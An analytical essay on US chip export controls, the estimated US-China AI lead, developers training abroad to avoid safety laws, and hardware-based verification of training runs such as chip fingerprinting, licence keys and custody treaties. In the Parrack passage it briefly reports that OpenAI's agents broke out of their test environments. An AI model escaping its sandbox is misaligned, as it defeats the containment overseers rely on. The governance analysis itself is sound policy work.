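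Making the attempts is the same kind of work as answering a user's question. Each copy of the model can run on one server or a few and sends back mostly text, so a developer can spread this work over many small clusters, or use weaker chips, and save the best cluster for adjusting the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, which they can use for simpler parts of this work.

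As a result, total computing power matters more, and Chinese developers are short of it. DeepSeek has limited its chatbot since mid-November in order to free chips for training, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscriptions in July soon after a release. Engineers at both companies and at Alibaba said that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research over the past year. Limits on total supply, such as the memory controls, have become harder to avoid than limits on the size of a single cluster.

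### Sixteen times the computing power, seven months ahead

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. These comparisons use public release dates. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's figure because American companies often keep their best models in-house for longer before release.

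According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute calculates from past trends that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of computing power has added a little over three months to the lead. A large advantage in hardware gives only a modest lead in time because each further step in ability takes a multiple of the computation needed for the last one.

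The institute attributes the other half of the difference to distillation, which it thinks recovers about six and a half months. That estimate is based on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's published experiments. ChinaTalk suspects that following closely helps in other ways. A developer a few months behind can buy older training data at a fraction of the original price and skip experiments that others have shown to fail.

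In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan argued that limited access to large-scale computing has pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models and wide adoption. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that a country's total number of chips matters less than whether one laboratory can gather enough of them in one place, and that China appeared to have enough to match training runs of about 100,000 GPUs. Both arguments help to explain why the observed gap between American and Chinese models is small. Neither implies that Chinese developers could easily take the lead, since American laboratories can copy efficient methods too.

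The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the November rule might do. If Chinese laboratories lost all their rented chips, which make up a third of what they can use for frontier training, the American computing advantage would grow from 16 times to 24, and the lead would widen by about two months. Ending distillation would widen it by about six and a half months. Measures against distillation, which no export control agency administers, could therefore widen the lead more than closing the rental market.

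Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that the gap between US and Chinese models could reach nine months. On one widely used index, it reported, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. These scores cannot reflect the new rule, because both models were trained before it took effect. The index had also recently changed its tests, which lowered Chinese results slightly. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

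## Could chip rules stop an American or allied developer from training abroad?

The chip rules would not stop an American developer from training in Britain, and no version since 2022 would have done so. BIS designed them to keep computing power away from China and other countries under arms embargoes. It would need new rules to deal with a developer that left to avoid an American safety law. The controls might still help domestic regulation indirectly, if they keep Chinese developers so far behind that American ones can slow down without being overtaken.

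### What a developer would be escaping

At the end of 2026, developers have few rules to escape by training abroad. No federal statute requires a company to get permission, or pass a test, before it starts a frontier training run. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

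Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes all three as transparency laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and thinks they are no longer enough. He wants outside experts to test the largest models for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model's release. In November he went further and proposed "speed limits" on AI systems that build their successors (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). These are proposals, and the White House accord on AI safety that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary.

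No company would move a data centre abroad to avoid publishing a report. But suppose Congress required a safety licence for any training run of 10^26 operations or more in the United States, and the licence took months to get. A developer could order 40,000 H100s for a site abroad and complete such a run there in about 12 weeks. Congress might try to extend the law to the developer's training abroad, but BIS would face the simpler question of whether it could withhold the chips.

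### Four moves under four sets of rules

The table shows what that order would have required on four dates if the developer owned the chips, kept its parent company where it was and had no customers from China, Macau or another D:5 country.

| Rules | US developer to the UK | US developer to Malaysia | US developer to the UAE | British developer at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | No licence | No licence | Licence, presumption of approval | No licence |
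| Diffusion rule as written | No licence, but a signed certificate | Licence, unless BIS had approved the operator | Licence, unless BIS had approved the operator | No licence, but a signed certificate |
| Summer 2026, after the July rule on the UAE | No licence | No licence | No licence for eight named American companies, licence for others | No licence |
| After 19 November 2026 | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports to BIS | No licence for eight named American companies, licence for others | No licence |

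Britain is open to training under all four rules in the table. The diffusion rule was the strictest, but a developer from San Francisco or London could have used its exception for allied buyers in Britain. The exception's certificate did not cover safety or limit the models that the buyer trained for itself. The same was true in Norway, Japan and the other allied countries.

Only the diffusion rule dealt with training itself, and only in Malaysia and the UAE, where approved operators would have needed permission to train large closed models.

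Malaysia is the oddest case, because BIS excluded American-headquartered companies from the November rule's licence requirement there. An American developer could now build in Johor without a licence even if it was avoiding American safety law, while a British developer would need one. BIS had a sensible reason, since it was worried about chips reaching China and trusts American companies more than others to prevent that.

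OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are on the approved list for the UAE, so they could build clusters there as freely as in London. Anthropic is not on the list and would need a licence to build its own cluster there.

The diffusion rule required American companies with universal validated end user status to keep half of their computing power in the United States, but a developer building only in allied countries did not need that status. Even a company with that status and a million H100s could have put enough of them in Britain and Norway to perform 10^26 operations in about a week.

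In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that American developers "may need to build large clusters" in other countries to keep their lead. It wanted those clusters to be in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse. Britain would pass that test regardless of how strict its safety laws were.

### Moving the parent, or renting

A developer could also move its parent company. If it moved to London, it would still not need a licence for chips in Britain, but since November 2026 it would lose the American exemption in Malaysia. Moving to Singapore would be worse, because buyers based there now need a licence to receive advanced chips at home. The current rules therefore favour a company that trains abroad but keeps its headquarters in America, where the courts can easily reach it.

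Most developers rent at least some of their chips, which makes it even easier to move training abroad. The November rule limits rented computing power only for customers from Macau and D:5 countries, so an American developer could rent a large cluster from a British data centre without BIS approval.

The exemption is less certain to apply if an American developer rents from a Malaysian or Australian company in Johor, because the company buying the chips would not qualify. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", so the supplier would have to argue that the tenant was the end user. If BIS disagreed, it would have more control over an American developer that rents in Malaysia than over one that builds there.

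### Refusing chips to a haven

The United States might be able to stop a developer from training abroad by refusing chips to the host country. Nvidia designs the leading chips in California and TSMC makes them with American tools, so no country could host frontier training for long if the United States cut off its supply. The largest cluster has been doubling in size about every seven months. If that continued, a developer that had a cluster of that size when its supply stopped would have less than a third of the largest cluster's capacity a year later, and less than a tenth after two years.

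But the threat works slowly and would not prevent the first run. Europe has perhaps 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 10 per cent. If China's share is 4.6 million H100 equivalents, as the Institute for Progress estimates, Europe's would be roughly 2.3 million. These figures differ in date and method, so the comparison is only rough, but a developer looking for 40,000 H100s would need less than 2 per cent of Europe's existing computing power.

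BIS has begun to claim some control over installed chips when their use changes. It could likewise require a licence when a data centre starts to host frontier training that no safety regulator has approved. But a data centre that was already renting to the developer would not be exporting or transferring anything, which is the same difficulty that arises with existing Chinese tenants. The surest penalty would again be to refuse future chips.

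Refusing chips to a whole country would also hurt its banks, universities and hospitals, which had nothing to do with the developer. BIS could instead put only the departed company on the Entity List. But the company could then rent computing power from Microsoft or Amazon in London, so BIS would have to stop American cloud companies from serving it. Congress could do that more directly with a law about cloud companies.

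The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could refuse chips for Britain only by claiming worldwide reach, as it did in January 2025, and requiring licences for a close ally. The government abandoned its January 2025 rule after four months, even though the rule set no cap on British companies in Britain. In November 2026 BIS said the United States was "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". A government that wants to sell chips abroad will hesitate to make foreign buyers wonder whether a dispute over safety law could end their supply. Some allies could also retaliate. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that TSMC uses, and South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's chips.

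An administration that had just persuaded Congress to require licenses for frontier training might care more about havens from that requirement than the current one does. It could model its threats on the penalties, such as import restrictions, that BIS warned of in November for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule. Penalizing Britain for having a different view of AI safety would be a much larger step, and the threat would probably be empty unless the developer was doing something that frightened both governments.

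The easier way to close a haven is for the host country to adopt similar rules. Amodei suggests a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely among its members, deny them to others and adopt compatible safety standards. Other countries could join if they met those standards. Chips would be a strong incentive for a country such as Malaysia, which has few of its own and wants to host data centres. They would be a weaker incentive for a founding member to tighten lax safety rules, because members would have promised to share chips freely. The United States would have to threaten expulsion, which is about as drastic as refusing chips to Britain today.

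### Safety conditions on a chip licence

Instead of refusing a licence, BIS could try allowing the chips on condition that the buyer trains safely. Its licences and approvals for data centres already carry conditions that go well beyond the sale, such as requiring operators to accept American inspectors, screen staff and customers, and protect model weights. The diffusion rule would have required approved operators to get permission for frontier training, which shows that BIS thought it could attach conditions to training too.

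The purpose of these conditions fits the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip rules. The Act allows controls that protect national security or significantly further American foreign policy. Its more specific aims include keeping goods out of weapons programmes, terrorism and deliberate attacks on critical infrastructure. A condition that stops foreign agents from stealing a model's weights falls easily within the Act.

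BIS also has a reasonable basis for requiring developers to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It cited this danger in the diffusion rule as a reason for controlling AI, because a model trained on biological data could help non-experts produce such weapons cheaply. BIS could argue that a model trained in London would be just as dangerous as one trained in Malaysia, especially if the developer published its weights.

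Loss of control is harder to fit into the Act. A rule against "activities undertaken specifically" to disrupt infrastructure does not obviously cover an AI system that disrupts it against its developer's wishes. BIS would do better to rely on the Act's broader language about national security and foreign policy. It could also cite the diffusion rule, which quotes a 2024 presidential memorandum warning that harmful outcomes "could occur even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack protections. That sentence is background in a rule BIS has since rescinded, so it shows how officials once reasoned but gives BIS no legal authority.

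BIS's real reason for imposing a condition on a departing developer would be its weakest justification. If the condition were mainly meant to stop companies from avoiding a domestic law, BIS would be using export controls to enforce a policy that the Act does not mention. Under the Act, the government is also meant to preserve American technological leadership and keep its controls focused on serious threats to national security. A developer could argue that slowing an American company's work in an allied country does the opposite. Courts have limited power to review BIS's decisions under the Act, so a doubtful condition might stand for some time. Congress could remove the doubt by writing the condition into the law that created the safety licence.

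BIS can attach the condition only to a licence, an exception or an approval, and a British buyer currently needs none of these. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule abolished the programme for approved data centres and the exception for allied buyers. One light way for BIS to restore some control would be to require a licence for all destinations again and exempt allied buyers that sign a certificate, as it planned in 2025. The certificate could include a promise to hold a safety licence from the United States, or from a country with similar rules, before any training run of 10^26 operations or more.

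BIS would then only have to check whether the developer had the licence. It has engineers who understand chips, but its licensing officers have never had to judge whether a model is safe. A certificate of this kind would also bind a British developer in Britain, which an American licensing law could not easily do. British ministers might well object to American safety rules being attached to every shipment of chips, unless the United States accepted British licences as equivalent to its own.

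### Buying time with a lead over China

Chip controls could be useful even if they don't hold back a developer that moves abroad. If the United States slows its own companies with safety rules, Chinese developers may overtake them. Chip controls widen the American lead, so the government can regulate at home without losing it. If that is right, American companies also lose their best argument for being allowed to train elsewhere, which is that only a company free of safety rules can stay ahead of China.

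Amodei has made this case for some time. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he agreed that China would overtake the United States if Americans slowed down on their own, and suggested using export controls to create a lead. With a two-year lead, he said, American developers might spend six months making their systems safe. He acknowledged that the plan might be futile.

In September, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a programme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries to agree limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The limits depend most on the lead, because he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow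 China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he therefore asked policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation.

He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. But the best Chinese models are only about seven months behind, so by his own reasoning American companies cannot yet delay for a year. In the interview he proposed using a quarter of the lead, which would be less than eight weeks. Anthropic has argued that stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would be about enough for the delay he has in mind. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it would gain from both measures.

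How much a safety licence would shorten the lead depends on how the licence worked. Suppose the licence took three months and developers trained a new generation of models every six months. If they could start the next run while waiting to release the last model, the licence would delay them by three months only once. If every run had to wait for its own licence, each generation would take nine months, and a seven-month lead would disappear during the third generation, assuming Chinese developers kept up their old pace.

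ChinaTalk doubts that safety laws would eliminate the American lead, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If American companies held back new models for six months to test them, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy them, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. Restricting how much computing power American companies use for research would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. A licence that delayed each training run would work more like this restriction, so it would shrink the lead more than a testing delay would.

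Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that the lead in months is the wrong thing to measure. Writing for the research organisation Forethought, he argues that the lasting American advantage is in computing power, which he puts at nine to one. He would limit the computing power that companies spend on research and let them go on serving customers. Take China's total as one unit and suppose that it spends half on research:

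- China has 0.5 left for running its AI systems.
- If one American developer matches China's research, the United States has 8.5 left, or 17 times as much.
- If four American developers each match it, the United States has 7 left, or 14 times as much.

Parrack also thinks a slower pace might not set the companies back much, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to pauses and a cancelled release after its agents broke out of their test environments. The companies could also use the time to protect their models from theft, which could quickly erase any lead.

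His argument depends on the chip controls more than Amodei's does. If Chinese companies doubled their computing power through smuggling, rentals or Huawei's production, the ratio would fall to 4.5 to one. If each doubling is worth a little over three months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the American lead in ability would shrink by about that much. The United States would still have far more computing power, so a moderate slowdown would remain possible, but with less room for mistakes.

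80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* has brought the case to a wider audience, arguing that China is keeping up only with American help. It also quotes the opposite view from David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". The two sides roughly agree on the size of the gap but disagree about whether Chinese developers could close it without American chips and models.

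### How large a lead is enough?

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, objects that no one knows when the American lead would be large enough. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, and none had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which doesn't establish when regulation could begin. Qian expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. She also notes that one way to widen the gap is to develop American AI faster, even by using AI to improve itself, which is what Amodei wants to slow down.

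Supporters of the controls could answer this by naming the required lead in advance. A law might, for example, bring in a three-month licence once independent tests had put the best Chinese models at least nine months behind for a year. No one Qian quoted had proposed anything so specific, and a government anxious about China could easily raise the threshold once it was met.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States should not stop while China continues, but doubts that a general lead in AI means much. A country could have the best model and still be behind in drones, factories or cyber defence. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead might lead China to act before it was too late, perhaps against Taiwan. Action against Taiwan would be especially dangerous for a policy based on chips, because TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's best chips there.

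Others reject the slowdown itself. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump refused to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) sides with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, disliked the plan for the opposite reason, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and keep American companies in control.

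That reaction is a problem for the last part of Amodei's programme, an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wants the United States to negotiate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In the syndicated report that NDTV carried, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said that China would want the controls lifted if Washington asked for its cooperation. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. If Beijing insisted on ending chip controls, Washington would have to choose between the agreement and the lead that was supposed to make it safe to slow down without an agreement.

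## What would direct legal reach over training add?

A government that wants to regulate AI training as well as chips needs a legal connection to training runs abroad, because a law that applied only at home would miss them.

The simplest basis for applying US law to training abroad is the developer's nationality. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, for example, makes it a crime for an American company to bribe a foreign official anywhere. Congress could write a training law the same way, but it would have to say clearly that the law applies abroad, because American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States.

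A government can also claim authority over goods made with its country's technology, forbid its citizens to help with certain work abroad, or set conditions for selling in its market. Regulators have tried versions of all four for AI, and a developer could avoid each one in a different way.

| Connection | Rule that used it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality, in this case the cloud provider's | Proposed US cloud rule of January 2024 | Rent from a foreign provider |
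| American technology | Diffusion rule's control on model weights | Train on chips made without American tools, or publish the weights |
| Help from citizens | BIS policy statement of May 2025 | Employ no Americans |
| Access to the market | EU AI Act | Stay out of the EU market |

### Weights made on American chips

The diffusion rule added an entry to the control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Sending such weights anywhere in the world would have required a licence unless an exception applied.

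The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated training computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities because, for a given design, more computation generally produces better performance. It set the threshold for controlling weights at 10^26 operations because weights of smaller models were already stored around the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. BIS planned to presume denial of license applications to export controlled weights outside the United States and the 18 allies. Unlike a smuggled chip, stolen weights can be copied without limit.

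BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad. Under the chip version of the foreign direct product rule, chips come under US control if the factory that makes them uses American machines. The diffusion rule extended this reasoning to weights by treating the data centre as the factory, the chips as its equipment and the weights as its product. Weights trained abroad on controlled chips would have come under American law even if the developer, the data centre and all the staff were foreign.

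Akin Gump reports that BIS considered advanced Chinese-designed chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, likely to be subject to the EAR because they relied on American technology or equipment. If BIS was right, a model trained on these chips would also have met the weight rule's production test.

Suppose a Swiss company had used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model on its own H100s in Zurich. What it did next would have determined whether the weight control required a licence:

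- keeping the weights on its own machines in Zurich: no licence
- letting customers abroad use the model over the internet: no licence, because BIS put no new limits on this kind of access
- copying the weights to its own data centre in Brazil: licence needed, presumption of denial
- publishing the weights for anyone to download: no licence

Under the AI diffusion rule, a British company could have used an exception to copy its model's weights to its own data centre in Brazil, provided the site met BIS's security conditions. It would not have had to test the model for dangerous abilities. The rule's control on weights was meant to prevent their theft or diversion.

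The exemption for published weights seems at odds with that aim, since publication gives the model to everyone. BIS reasoned that open models were less capable than the best closed ones, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also thought small companies and safety researchers gained a lot from open models. It described this as its judgement "for now".

Open models would also have loosened the control on closed ones. The threshold was to rise with the computation needed to match the best published model, because there would be no reason to steal a weaker model than one available for free. With leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind the frontier, a new closed model would have stayed under control for roughly half a year. Developers could also have built on published models. If the best one had taken 10^26 operations to train, they could have added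 2.5 × 10^25, about six weeks of training on 20,000 H100s, without needing a licence for the resulting model.

BIS tried to address training inside the United States by warning American cloud providers. If an Emirati company's California subsidiary rented chips to train a model above the threshold, for example, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad. A provider that ignored the risk might have aided a violation.

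In November 2026, BIS removed both the export control entry for model weights and the foreign direct product rule that covered them, Holland & Knight report. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the equivalent rule for chips. BIS therefore still claims authority over an H100 that a French company orders from Taiwan, though the company normally needs no licence. It no longer claims authority over the weights that the company trains on that chip.

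### Help with weapons and military intelligence

On the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, BIS published a short policy statement about training for particular purposes. BIS (2025) warned that companies might need a licence if they knew that a model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement concerns training for parties based in Macau or D:5 countries and covers three kinds of activity:

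- supplying advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, that will use them for the training
- turning chips already installed abroad over to the training
- helping with the training as a "US person", a category that includes American citizens and companies wherever they are

The statement sets no minimum amount of computing power. A supplier who knew that a Malaysian provider would use 64 H100s to train a model for Chinese military intelligence could need a licence, even though the cluster is far below any of BIS's other limits. The third item does not mention American chips, so an American engineer who worked for that provider could need a licence to help with the run even if it used only Chinese hardware.

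It is difficult to prove what people knew. A general-purpose model can write advertisements and analyse intercepted messages, and its developer may sell it for both. If a Hangzhou company trains such a model for commercial use, a supplier may have no reason to foresee a military customer two years later. The statement covers the clearest cases, but the parties also have most reason to hide those.

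Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the statement covers training outside the United States. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* cautions that the guidance published that day does not have the status of official rules. BIS was explaining how it read existing restrictions on dangerous end uses, and it warned that foreign companies could be added to the Entity List for such training "even where no violation of the EAR occurs".

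The November 2026 rule on rented chips uses computing power as its test instead of purpose, and it exempts recommender systems. According to Holland & Knight, its preamble also covers a data centre whose customer provides models to a D:5 company. This could affect a Singaporean developer that rents chips for its own work and then sells the finished model in China.

### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

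In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. It was based partly on an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. According to National Law Review, the companies and their foreign resellers would also have had to report to the government any foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks. The rule would have let the Commerce Department restrict or ban access for particular customers or countries.

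Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* noted that the proposed rule's definition of covered models was broad enough to include all sufficiently large ones. The Commerce Secretary was to set the technical limits later. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defined a customer as whoever contracts with the provider for an account, so the checks would have started with the person who signed up, who might not be the one training the model.

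Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, if a Chinese laboratory had rented 5,000 H100s from an American company in Virginia, the provider would have had to identify the laboratory and report any large enough training run. The laboratory could have avoided this by renting from a Malaysian company instead. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* observed that, on its face, the proposal left out foreign providers.

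The department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the basis for the reporting duty, when he returned to office in January 2025. The 2021 order was a separate basis for the identity checks, but the department did not bring them into force either.

### Access to a market

The EU's AI Act attaches duties to a general-purpose model when a company places it on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. If training took more than 10^25 operations, which a cluster of 20,000 H100s can perform in about 17 days, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a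 company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties generally do not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research, even if it is more dangerous than any model on sale.

The United States could use the same method against a developer that left to avoid an American safety law. Congress could require any company that sells a frontier model to American customers to hold a safety licence, so a developer in London would have to get the licence or give up its American sales. Few commercial developers could afford to give up those sales. But the law would have little effect on a developer that had government funding or released its weights abroad for free.

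### The case for relying on hardware

Training rules are useful only if a government can find out about the training and act on what it learns. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that hardware suits this purpose because it has four properties:

- It is detectable. Large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a building that draws a lot of power.
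- It is excludable. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, but it is much harder to keep people away from data, algorithms or trained models.
- It is quantifiable. Companies can measure and report computing power, and inspectors can check the figures.
- Its supply is concentrated, since a few companies dominate chip design, the most advanced lithography and manufacturing.

These properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence who builds which systems and when. The paper also warns that badly designed controls could harm privacy and concentrate power. It doesn't claim that hardware rules make other rules unnecessary.

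One can extend the paper's argument. If nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of chips, and American law covers almost all the good ones, then the United States can control frontier training without passing a law about it. BIS reasoned similarly in the diffusion rule, saying that hostile countries could not produce their own advanced model weights without thousands of advanced chips. The main objections are that chip controls don't show what anyone is training, and that they apply at the point of sale, often long before the training run that matters.

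### Five tests

The table compares the two approaches as governments could apply them today.

| Test | Rules on hardware | Rules on training |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials see a breach? | Often at large sites, seldom when the breach is in how someone uses the chips | Seldom, without access to the developer's records or staff |
| Can they stop it in advance? | Yes, before the chips arrive | Only if the law requires permission for each run |
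| Can the rule tell dangerous training from harmless? | Hardly at all | Yes, once there is a model to test |
| Does it bind allies' companies? | Yes, if the United States accepts the diplomatic cost | Only if they sell in the regulated market or their own government has a similar law |
| How long does it last? | Until other countries make enough good chips | Until legislators change it, though its thresholds go out of date |

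Analysts can find a site with 20,000 H100s on satellite images, though they may not learn who the tenant is. A company that broke a training rule might leave no evidence that outsiders could see. It could send a model's weights abroad in minutes or skip a safety test without anyone outside noticing. Regulators would have to rely on independent evaluators inside the company, or on employees willing to report violations.

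BIS can prevent a training run by refusing to license the chips for export, but refusing an operator's next order would not interrupt a run that had already begun. Requiring a licence for each training run would let a regulator block the run before it started. Neither the EU nor the United States requires one, so existing training laws also do little to stop a run in time.

The clearest advantage of training rules is that they can target particular dangers. President Biden's 2023 order set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A cluster of 757 H100s, just below the November 2026 threshold, could do that much computation in less than five days. A larger cluster training a film recommender would be over the limit unless BIS accepted that it qualified for the exemption. A training law could treat the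 two models differently based on what they do. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the EU and California also use computation to decide which developers to regulate.

Hardware rules can reach allied companies more fully than a training law could. A training law based on American nationality would not cover a French developer such as Mistral, and one based on access to the American market would cover only the models Mistral sold there. BIS could require a licence for Mistral's chips regardless of where Mistral sold its models, though BIS gave up its last attempt at worldwide licensing.

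If Huawei caught up with Nvidia, American chip controls would lose most of their effect, but duties to test and report would still make sense. However, training laws that use a computation threshold also lose coverage over time. If the computation needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, which is below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

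### Chips that check or enforce the rules

Some researchers want to combine the two approaches by building checks on training into the chips. Yonadav Shavit set out one design in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would then check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched runs the developer had declared.

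The sample could be small. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them, a fifth of the total, for a forbidden run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 0.8 chance of not being one of them, so the chance that 20 chips would all miss the run is:

0.8^20 = 0.012

Inspectors would catch the company almost 99 per cent of the time. If it used only 1 per cent of its chips, they would need to examine about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. The calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the chips and that nobody has tampered with the records.

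Chips could also be designed to stop working unless their operators renew a digital licence every few months, much as some hardware already needs a key from its maker. A regulator could withhold the licence from an operator that broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues also discuss requiring several parties to approve a large training run, so that no company or government could start one alone.

Chips that need a key to run would fix the timing problem, because officials could stop them after they were installed. But the chips couldn't detect whether a model was dangerous, so a regulator would have to judge that under a training law and give keys only to developers with a safety licence.

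The obstacles are considerable. Tens of thousands of older chips without the feature would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations. Owners have physical possession of their chips, so they may find ways to disable the controls. Foreign buyers would worry that Washington could switch off their data centres during an unrelated dispute. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Opponents of the diffusion rule warned that its limits would push buyers towards Huawei, and requiring such a feature could do the same.

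### Agreements on the custody of chips

A treaty would remove the need for a legal connection to each developer, because governments would consent to inspections on their own territory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a registered site open to monitoring.

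The limit of sixteen H100s, which fit in two ordinary servers, is about 47 times lower than the one in BIS's rule on rented chips. At 35 per cent utilisation, that many chips would need more than five and a half years to reach 10^24 operations. Such a low limit makes it hard to train a forbidden model secretly on small clusters, but it would also subject many universities and hospitals to inspection. A higher limit would spare them but leave more room for cheating, especially as training becomes more efficient.

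Custody would cover chips that are already installed, and it would not depend on American control of TSMC's tools. Inspectors could count new chips at the few factories that make them, but existing chips would be harder to count. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by enough chips to build 65 clusters of 20,000 H100s, so inspectors who found no hidden clusters could not be confident that none existed.

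Both governments would also have to accept foreign inspectors in data centres that hold commercial secrets and perhaps military work. Counting the chips would not show what they were training, so inspectors would need records like those in Shavit's design, or access to the developers and their models.
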